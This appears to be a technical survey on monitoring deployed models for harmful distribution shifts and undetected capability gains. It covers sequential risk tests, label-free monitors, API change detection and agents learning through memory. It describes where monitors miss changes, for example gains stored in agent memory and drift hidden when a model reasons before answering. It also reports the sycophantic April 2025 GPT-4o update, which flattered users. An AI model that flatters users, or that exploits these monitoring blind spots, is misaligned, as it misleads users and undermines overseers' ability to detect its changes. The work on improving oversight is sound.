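*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) argues that alarms about harmless shifts cause delays and add substantially to the cost of running a model. The paper simulates one existing method, the conformal test martingale, which accumulates evidence that new cases no longer resemble earlier ones. The method behaved much the same during a slow drift that barely affected the model's accuracy as during one that damaged it.

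One proposed test reacts only to a harmful shift, a change in the data that raises a model's error by more than a set tolerance. Several research groups have since extended it. These tests rarely raise needless alarms, but they treat improvements as harmless changes and so don't flag them.

### The sequential test

The test tracks a model's risk, which is its average loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate.

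The operator first chooses a tolerance ε, say 5 percentage points, and uses labelled reference data to estimate the source risk R₀, the model's risk under normal conditions. If the model gets 80 of 1,000 reference cases wrong, its measured error rate is 8%, but the true rate could be higher, so the program calculates an upper confidence bound U, about 10% here.

After release, the program follows the running risk R̄ₜ, the average risk over all cases up to time t. As each label arrives, it calculates a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the running risk. It raises an alarm when

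Lₜ > U + ε.

In this example, the alarm goes off once the program can be confident that the running error rate is above 15%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence for Lₜ, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so the operator can check after every case. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a single check, and false alarms would add up over repeated checks. The confidence sequence needs a wider margin, so real damage takes longer to prove.

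The test chooses between two hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε at every time t
- alternative: R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε at some time t

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. A false alarm can happen only if U is below the true source risk or Lₜ is at some time above the true running risk. If each of these has a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

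This guarantee requires only that the loss has a fixed maximum, the cases are independent, and the labels arrive eventually. The data may change in any way. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that DDM and similar error-rate alarms offer no such guarantee under continuous monitoring.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on handwritten digits that they had distorted in several ways, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a human. They also added three levels of fog to colour photographs and used a classifier that gives a set of possible answers. Only the thickest fog consistently made the set miss the right answer more often than their 5-point tolerance allowed. A detector that measured only changes in the images could not have distinguished the harmful changes from the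 rest.

### Improvement satisfies the null hypothesis

Suppose a model only ever improves, so that its risk after release is never above R₀. Then its running risk, which is an average of those risks, is never above R₀ either. Since ε is zero or more,

R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ ≤ R₀ + ε at every time t.

An improvement falls under the null hypothesis, so the limit on false alarms applies to it. If a test limits false alarms to 5%, the probability that an improvement ever raises an alarm is also at most 5%. This limit holds for an improvement of any size and any amount of data, whereas a test's power to detect a change normally grows with more data. Podkopaev and Ramdas state explicitly that they treat shifts that decrease the risk as benign.

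The real probability is usually far below 5%. Let g be the gain, R₀ − R̄ₜ. The condition for an alarm can be rearranged as

(Lₜ − R̄ₜ) + (R₀ − U) > ε + g.

The left side is the combined error of the two bounds, so the test raises an alarm only if that error exceeds the tolerance plus the gain. This becomes less likely as the gain grows. If a model's error rate falls from 8% to 3% and the tolerance is 5 points, the bounds would have to be wrong by more than 10 points in total.

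An earlier gain can also delay the alarm for a later decline, because the running risk averages over the whole period since release. Suppose the source risk is 8%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the error rate jumps to 20% after 10,000 cases. If the error rate had been 8% until then, the running risk would pass 13% after about 7,100 more cases. If it had been 2%, this would take about 15,700 more. Starting a new test at every case would avoid the delay, but with a much weaker guarantee. With δ at 5%, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 cases.

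Other monitors with the same kind of tolerance have the same blind spot. In *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), for example, an alarm means that a decision already in use has become inadequate by more than a set margin. But a guarantee that covers continuous monitoring can be two-sided. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* tests for changes in calibration, so in principle it could react to a model that has become right more often than its confidence implies.

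The sequential test is also easy to reverse, because "harmful" refers only to the loss that the operator chose. Suppose the operator regularly probes whether the hypothetical coding assistant can find software flaws, and its success rate rises from 5% to 60%. If a failure counts as a loss, the risk falls from 95% to 40%, and the test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, even though the operator is measuring the right task. If a success counts as a loss, the risk rises by 55 percentage points, and a few dozen probes would probably be enough to raise an alarm. The guarantee is the same in both cases. Reversing the test doesn't help with tasks the operator doesn't probe.

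### Replacing the labels with a second model

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for operators who can't get labels after release. They trained a second model to predict the first model's error on each case. Its predictions explained just 10% to 26% of the variation in error in their main experiments, but it only has to rank cases well enough to separate most large errors from most small ones.

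The program uses labelled reference data to choose two thresholds, one for the true error and one for the predicted error. It looks for a pair that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After release, it calculates the share of cases whose predicted error is above the threshold, subtracts the share of false flags in the reference data, and allows for chance. The result is a lower bound on the share of large errors, and this bound replaces Lₜ.

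This works only if false flags don't become more common after release. The operator can't check that assumption without labels, although Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings.

Across 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets, their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which put the second model's predictions straight into the original test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted a shift as harmful for each method if that method would have flagged it using the true errors. They made a fairer comparison on US census data by applying one definition of harm to both methods. They trained models to predict income in one state in 2014 and tested them on other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts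 and the simpler one 1%.

Reversing this version to look for gains would be riskier than reversing the original. The program would count cases that look like successes, which works only if confident mistakes don't become more common. That condition failed for the model of the online tutoring data in the previous section, which stayed confident while its accuracy fell. A reversed test could report such a decline as an improvement.

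### When the model adapts after release

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free test to models that update themselves on unlabelled data. The extended test compares the average risk of all the versions so far with the original model's risk on reference data. Because the reference is fixed, a long series of small declines in performance can add up to an alarm. Small improvements keep the average below the original risk, which satisfies the null hypothesis, so they can't trigger an alarm however many accumulate.

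The program uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its error. Updates can change how confident a model is, so after each one the program runs the new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases to adjust the uncertainty threshold. As in the method of Amoukou and colleagues, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how often the stand-in is wrong.

Schirmer and colleagues tested four ways of adapting image classifiers, with a tolerance of 5 points and a false-alarm limit of 20%. When they added heavy noise to the images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every method. It did not go off on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also went off when they made a model adapt so fast that it gave the same answer for every image.

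This monitor comes closer than most to having the data an operator would need to notice a gain. After every update, it has the new version's results on 1,000 labelled cases and could report whether accuracy on them has risen, but it uses the results only to set a threshold.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach relies on the observation that models which agree on familiar data often disagree on data they handle badly. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this pattern in D3M, a monitor they present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

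One such test uses a classifier whose last layer is trained to produce a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. Random draws from that range give many alternative sets of answers. For each batch of normal, unlabelled data, the program measures how often each alternative set differs from the classifier's usual answers and records the highest rate. Repeating this over many batches gives the normal range for that highest rate. After release, the program does the same with new data and raises an alarm if the highest rate falls in, for example, the top 10% of the normal range.

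The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With batches of 50 cases, it detected 69% of batches of heart patients from other hospitals, 74% of batches of newly collected photographs, and 99% of batches of tissue slides from other hospitals. With batches of ten, these rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%. An older method, Detectron, detected 82%, 83% and 96% with batches of 50, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the heart patients.

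Hospital records gave a better test of whether D3M ignores harmless change. The researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, its performance dropped, and D3M detected the change.

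D3M's formal guarantee covers an idealised version that chooses between two answers. It assumes that the model is fixed, that the correct answer for each input doesn't change, and that the new data are not too different from the old. Under those assumptions, the false-alarm rate for harmless shifts is only slightly above the chosen level. A model that keeps learning violates the first assumption. If learning makes the model more certain, the alternative answers will tend to disagree less, which makes an alarm less likely.

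A newer monitor, described in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), also detects change in only one direction. It briefly retrains a model to contradict its own answers on new data while staying correct on a small labelled set. This is easier when the model was unsure about the new data, so the monitor raises an alarm when the loss on the labelled set is unusually low. If the model had become surer of its answers, the loss would be higher and there would be no alarm.

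The monitor did well at ignoring harmless shifts across 14 datasets, but its false-alarm guarantee applies only when the inputs have not shifted. The proof that it can detect harmful shifts covers only extreme ones. None of the ten benchmarks the researchers checked met the proof's condition.

### A few labels and many predictions

Many operators can afford to label a small share of cases. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combines those labels with a larger number of answers from another model. In its simplest form,

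estimated risk = (risk on unlabelled cases, by the other model's answers) + (true risk on labelled cases − risk on those same cases, by the other model's answers).

Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled cases is 12% when measured against the other model's answers. On the labelled cases, the same measurement gives 10%, but the true rate is 14%. The other model's answers make the error rate look 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 16%. A poor labelling model makes the estimate noisier, but the correction removes its bias on average. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about the labelling model's quality, although the operator must have at least one true label at every step.

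Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. As they made photographs noisier, a classifier's running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the original test, which used only the labelled cases. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free test raised no alarm during the experiment.

They also monitored a small language model as it answered questions, which became harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the new method and step 530 with labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a stronger labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest of the five models. These improvements are modest, but the extra answers are cheap.

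Like the tests it builds on, this monitor is designed not to signal improvement. It would be easier to reverse than the other label-saving methods, because its estimate is unbiased whether the risk rises or falls. The paper's confidence sequence gives both upper and lower bounds on the running risk, so an operator could use the same calculation to show that risk has fallen.

### What needless alarms cost

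*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) provides good evidence for ignoring harmless change. The researchers studied AI agents that write a program for a task, then test and improve it over several rounds. The finished program runs alone until an alarm triggers the agent to repair it. The researchers kept each program unchanged and altered its environment. In the arcade game Seaquest, for example, they made the divers swim away from the player's submarine. They counted a program as failing if its score fell below half of the original.

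A "general monitor" learned the usual ranges of many simple statistics from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when a run fell outside them. The researchers compared it with a rule that raised an alarm only when the number of successes in a run fell below half the program's usual average. The table shows results for three of the five task types.

| Task | Failures missed, general monitor | Alarms on working programs, general monitor | Failures missed, success rule | Alarms on working programs, success rule |
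|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 5% | 69% | 7% | 11% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 18% | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Managing a simulated online service | 0% | 52% | 8% | 0% |

The general monitor was good at detecting change, with false alarms on at most 3% of runs in an unchanged environment. But when the environment had changed and the program still worked, the monitor called the agent back unnecessarily in 52% to 69% of cases. The success rule caught nearly as many failures, or more, with far fewer unnecessary calls.

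Needless alarms matter less when responding to them takes little work. Cao and colleagues replayed 48 ten-day deployments of the online service, each with a change in the environment. The programs achieved 89% of their normal value when the general monitor called the agent and 74% when the programs' own checks did. With a full day's work deducted for each repair session, the figures were 81% and 70%. The general monitor remained the better choice until the deduction reached 3.7 days' work per session. An operator worried about dangerous capabilities might likewise find it worthwhile to run a short set of probes after every alarm.

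The success rule also works only where the program can detect its own success. In AppWorld, where programs compile reports from several apps, no such rule was available, and the general monitor missed 61% of failures.

Like the tests, this study's scoring does not distinguish improvement from harmless change. It counts a program as "working" if it kept at least half its score, even if it did better than before. An alarm about an improved program would therefore count as needless, and a researcher who tuned a monitor on these figures would be tuning it to suppress such alarms.

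### Reporting harmless change separately

A monitor could instead report every change and its kind. Codex came close to this when Cao and colleagues gave it records of Seaquest runs without telling it what had happened. It detected that the environment had changed in all 120 runs where the program was failing, and in none of the unchanged runs. It classified the program as failing in 94% of the failing runs, but in only 9% of the runs with harmless changes.

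In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) builds this distinction into a drift detector. The detector trains two classifiers to tell recent cases from older ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the inputs and the correct answers. If the first classifier succeeds, the inputs have changed. If the second outperforms the first, the correct answers for given inputs have changed too. The detector reports data drift as "virtual" and concept drift as "real". When the old and new inputs barely overlap, it reports "incomparable", because the data are not enough to tell whether the correct answers for similar inputs have changed.

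In 40 simulated runs, ten of which contained no change, the detector raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of change correctly every time. With so few runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%. The alarms came 500 to 1,650 cases after the change. Any delay in receiving labels delays the detection of concept drift by the same amount.

Oda also tested whether the diagnosis was useful. When only the inputs had changed, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 of a percentage point. Retraining only after "real" drift used no labels in that case, and it matched the accuracy of constant retraining when the correct answers had changed.

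A monitor can therefore report harmless change without treating it as an emergency. This monitor would still miss a capability gain, because it compares inputs and correct answers and does not examine the model. If the coding assistant learns to find software flaws, users' requests and the correct answers to them stay the same, so neither measure changes.

An operator could adapt the method by replacing the correct answer in the second classifier's input with a mark for whether the model's answer was right. The second measure would then respond when the model's success rate on similar inputs changed. Unlike an overall error rate, it would separate a real gain from a shift towards easier requests. This version would need scored answers, and nobody appears to have tested it. Like the PSI and the error-rate alarms, it would miss a gain on a task as rare as the assistant's flaw-finding.

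## Detecting change in deployed language models

Companies often update a language model without changing its name, so the model a customer uses today may differ from the one they tested last month. Some outside researchers check for this by scoring the model on fixed tasks. Others check only whether its output has changed, regardless of whether the model has become better or worse.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

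In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old. The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle | 83.6% | 35.2% |
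| Answering sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Giving an opinion in surveys | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions, with Wikipedia search | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on primes and from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers, but fell by almost nine points on the Wikipedia questions.

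Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than chance would explain. An average score can hide these changes. GPT-4 lost only 4.2 points on the medical exam, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

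The coding result is the most relevant to capability gains. The researchers submitted each reply to an automatic judge exactly as it arrived, and the June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems (70%), up from 26 (52%) for the March version, though some of that gain may be luck because the sample is small. An operator watching the original score would have seen it fall 42 points, from 52% to 10%, while the model was probably getting better at programming.

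Changes in formatting could also make a model seem to improve. In one Wikipedia example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer, but the software couldn't read it because the reply was in the wrong format. Some of the later rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may reflect better formatting rather than greater skill.

### Capability or behaviour?

According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the study used only prime numbers in its primes test, so the right answer was always "yes", and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed, not its capability. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. In their view, neither version was checking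 for factors, and only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still scored 84%, well above chance. But they drew from all the composites in the range, so a model could get many right by noticing that a number was even or ended in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of those composites.

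The June version had also stopped writing out its steps, even when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a drop of about 9 points, compared with 33 when the prompt included it. Most of the 33-point drop therefore seems to come from the June version no longer working through the problem, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reading.

They also had a general reason to expect stable capabilities. A chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly changes its behaviour. That was reasonable for chatbots in 2023, but it doesn't extend to a system that keeps acquiring skills after release. Their distinction between capability and behaviour still applies to such a system, because a rising score can also reflect a change in behaviour.

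### Comparing whole answers

Model equality testing checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model, without scoring the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed it in *Model Equality Testing* for people who use a model through an endpoint, an address where a company serves the model to other programs. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference model, or to the same endpoint at two times, and collects several answers to each prompt.

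The test compares the answers using the maximum mean discrepancy, which some operators also apply to embeddings of user traffic. For this test, the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where their tokens match. If we treat words as tokens, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" match in four of five positions.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models that continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions with watermarked text or quantized weights, which a provider stores less precisely to save money. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code. The test detected this change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though it still used the unrelated Wikipedia prompts.

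"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was.

A greater distance between two endpoints did not always mean a greater difference in skill. On coding problems, distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Two endpoints could be far apart and have nearly the same accuracy because they gave different wrong answers. The analysis also used the absolute value of the accuracy gap, so it does not show which endpoint was better.

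### One token of output

At a dollar per test, checking every hour costs $24 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method needs one token of output per request.

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest of these, usually between 5 and 20 of them. The tester sends the single letter "x" several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is

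S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ − a₀|,

where a₀ and a₁ are a token's earlier and later averages and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.55, −1.10 and −3.00, then S = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.05. The numbers fluctuate a little even when nobody has touched the model, so the program checks S against random reshuffles of the readings.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, while others have random noise added to their weights or some weights deleted. The researchers applied it to five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs are for hourly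 checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking costs far less than the algebra questions, but its advantage in overall accuracy is uncertain because the margins of error for the first and last rows overlap. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

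All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights only about as far as one ordinary step. A system that learned through such add-ons could therefore change for some time before the test detected it.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They asked several providers to confirm earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it regularly made changes.

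### Prompts with tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses only the text of the answers.

One detection method relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. On a border input, rounding and small hardware variations mean the answer can begin with either token. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the answer then always begins with the same one.

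To find border inputs, the program sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The program records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as the reference data, and later collects three new answers to each. For each prompt it calculates the total variation distance,

TV = ½ × Σ |p − q|,

where q is a token's share of the reference answers and p its share of the new ones. If the shares go from 50/50 to 100/0, TV is 0.5. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, since an unchanged 50/50 prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so only about once in a thousand checks.

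On an extended version of TinyChange, the method achieved an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and an AUC of 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The replacement was probably more capable, so the monitor may have detected a capability gain in a live service.

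### Gains raise alarms too

These tests avoid the main weakness of detectors that compare only inputs. The tester sends the same prompts both times, so P stays fixed and any difference must come from f, the system that answers them. S and TV are also symmetric, like the maximum mean discrepancy, so they detect gains as readily as losses.

These tests also don't depend on how often users request a task. If the hypothetical coding assistant learned to find software flaws through changes in its weights, a log-probability test could detect those changes using only the prompt "x", even if no one had asked for an exploit.

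An operator who holds the weights can check for changes by comparing two copies of the file, without using statistics. Statistical tests are more useful to customers, auditors and regulators. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that an audit applies only to the configuration the auditors examined, so a changed system needs a new audit. But outsiders often can't tell when a system has changed.

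Information from the provider may not help detect changes. OpenAI has attached a code to some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names in spring 2026 and found 37 to 223 different codes per name, even for names with a fixed release date. By contrast, log-probability tracking found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025. The periods differ, but the codes appear to change much more often than the models' output does.

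### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from these tests means only that the output has changed. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware. In the TinyChange experiments, a model that had learned from a conversation and one that had lost part of its weights could raise the same alarm.

Hardware changes have triggered alarms in practice. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares embeddings of the answers. When the monitor reported a change at one provider, the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Another provider's endpoint triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025, while the model developer's own endpoint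 triggered none.

A system that is always learning would behave like the unstable endpoint. Cursor can retrain its coding model every five hours, so a test sensitive enough to detect every update would raise about 1,750 alarms a year. If one update in 500 brought an important new skill and every update raised an alarm, the chance that a given alarm reflected a new skill would still be one in 500, the same as the operator would have guessed without the test.

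Some monitors might instead stop raising alarms. In a study of live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's log probabilities with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That rule suits an endpoint that changes occasionally, but if an endpoint changed every few hours, large values of S would become normal and might no longer trigger an alarm. *KBF* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to other providers, did not test methods that compare an endpoint with its own past, because frequent changes make them a poor fit.

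Leshin and colleagues' monitor also has a moving baseline. After each alarm, it resets the baseline to the latest answers, so its alarms do not measure the total change since the last full test.

### Skills stored outside the model

All of these tests can miss a gain that lies outside the model. If the coding assistant saves to its memory a procedure for finding flaws, the weights stay the same. A probe sent directly to the model gets the same answer as before, although the agent as a whole can now do more.

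The operator could send the probes through the complete agent instead, but the result would depend on how the memory works. Some agents add all their notes to every prompt, so the log probabilities after "x" would shift whenever the agent saved anything, even a user's preference for tabs over spaces. Other agents retrieve only the notes that seem relevant. The letter "x" is unlikely to retrieve a procedure for finding software flaws, so the test would probably detect nothing. To expose that skill, the operator would need a prompt that made the agent retrieve the procedure, and would therefore already need some idea of what to look for.

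### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A developer can know that a model has changed, test it extensively and still miss an important difference. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

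Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the model based on the test results and the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

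The update made GPT-4o flatter users more often without being asked, but the model could already do so on request. The increased sycophancy was therefore a change in behaviour, not a capability gain that monitoring missed. The case does show that measured results can look good while something unmeasured changes. User approval was an especially poor guide because people can prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

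A change detector would not have helped before release, since OpenAI already knew it had updated the model. OpenAI discovered the sycophancy within days because it affected ordinary conversations. The coding assistant's new skill would almost never come up, and a user who received a working exploit might have no reason to complain.

Behaviour can also shift without an announcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with results others obtained through the same interface in August. ChatGPT-5's balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed, while GPT-4o's results were about the same.

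### Finding out what changed

Several groups are working on methods that describe a change instead of just detecting it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that standard tests find only what their designers looked for. One approach it compares uses a language model to describe how two versions behave differently. Another compares the models' internal representations, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that such a comparison could hypothetically have flagged the GPT-4o update before release.

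Even a careful comparison of answers can miss a change in the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan also found that the shift was concentrated in a few traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. These tests measured behaviour, but the results of a capability probe could depend on the model's settings in the same way.

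The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) may be the most promising of these for the coding assistant. It compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to tokens, and it can pick up signs of what a model has recently learned even from unrelated text. If the results pointed to software exploits, the operator would know which capability probes to write, but would need to run them to measure how much the assistant had improved.

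## Agents that gain skill through memory or further training

The coding assistant's improvement in the earlier sections is an assumption, but researchers have measured gains of similar size in real systems, including agents whose model never changed. These gains are often uneven and vary from run to run, and some agents get worse as they learn.

### A stored program for the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 of these puzzles. The model solved 10% without notes and 99% when it could keep notes from one puzzle to the next.

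GPT-4o's weights stayed the same. Before each puzzle, a program retrieved the three most similar earlier puzzles and GPT-4o's answers to them. GPT-4o then revised its notes and attempted the new puzzle with the notes in its prompt. It had no information about which earlier answers were right, so it had to judge them itself.

Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tried combinations of the numbers and operations until one made 24. It saved the program in its notes and used much the same code for later puzzles.

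| GPT-4o's setup | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% |
| Detailed instructions, including how to run Python, but no notes | 19% |
| Similar earlier puzzles and answers pasted into the prompt, but no notes | 6% |
| Detailed instructions and notes | 99% |

An operator who tested GPT-4o in the ordinary way, without notes, would have recorded a score of 19%, even though that version also had instructions for running Python. A few puzzles later, the version with notes would have scored about 80 points higher. GPT-4o may always have been able to write a program that tries every combination, and a tester who suggested this approach would probably have seen a high score on the first day. In that case, the notes only helped the system use a capability it already had, but ordinary testing would still have missed that capability.

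The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept notes in the same way but still did the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%.

On other tasks, the detailed instructions accounted for much of the improvement. GPT-4o's score at filling in missing operators in equations rose from 50% with a plain prompt to 88% with the instructions alone and 99% with notes. On 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7 right with a plain prompt, 11 with the instructions and up to 15 with notes. GPT-4o did slightly worse on engineering questions with notes than with a plain prompt. The Game of 24 suits this kind of learning unusually well because one short program solves every puzzle.

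### Gains that an overall score hides

An agent's memory can be a program that controls what information the agent stores and how the agent retrieves it. Some developers have a language model rewrite this program over many rounds, using the overall score to judge progress. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory*, argue that a lot of progress does not show up in this score.

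They used BEAM, a set of questions about long conversation histories, and divided its questions among five capabilities:

- recalling facts
- keeping track of changes over time
- applying a user's preferences
- combining information from several conversations
- handling missing or conflicting evidence, for example by declining to answer

The study also examined the revisions that two earlier systems had made to their memory programs. Of those that did not raise the overall score, 80.5% raised the score for at least one capability.

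That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If all five scores rose or fell independently and at random, about 94% of revisions with no overall gain would still raise at least one score. Chance could easily move the scores, because the BEAM sets used to develop memory programs had only 18 to 43 questions per capability.

A better test of the hidden gains is whether keeping them improves the system. Chen and colleagues' PRISMEM system saves the best program for each capability and later merges them. It scored 63.4% on a larger set of BEAM questions, but only 53.2% when they removed the guidance by capability and used the overall score alone. This suggests that at least some of the hidden gains were real.

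Chen and colleagues found that a revision often helped one capability while harming another. The table shows four examples, with changes in percentage points.

| Revision | Changes over time | Missing or conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Store each interaction as a whole | +3.4 | −14.1 |
| Store each fact separately | −6.9 | +12.9 |
| Put events in chronological order | +5.6 | −9.4 |
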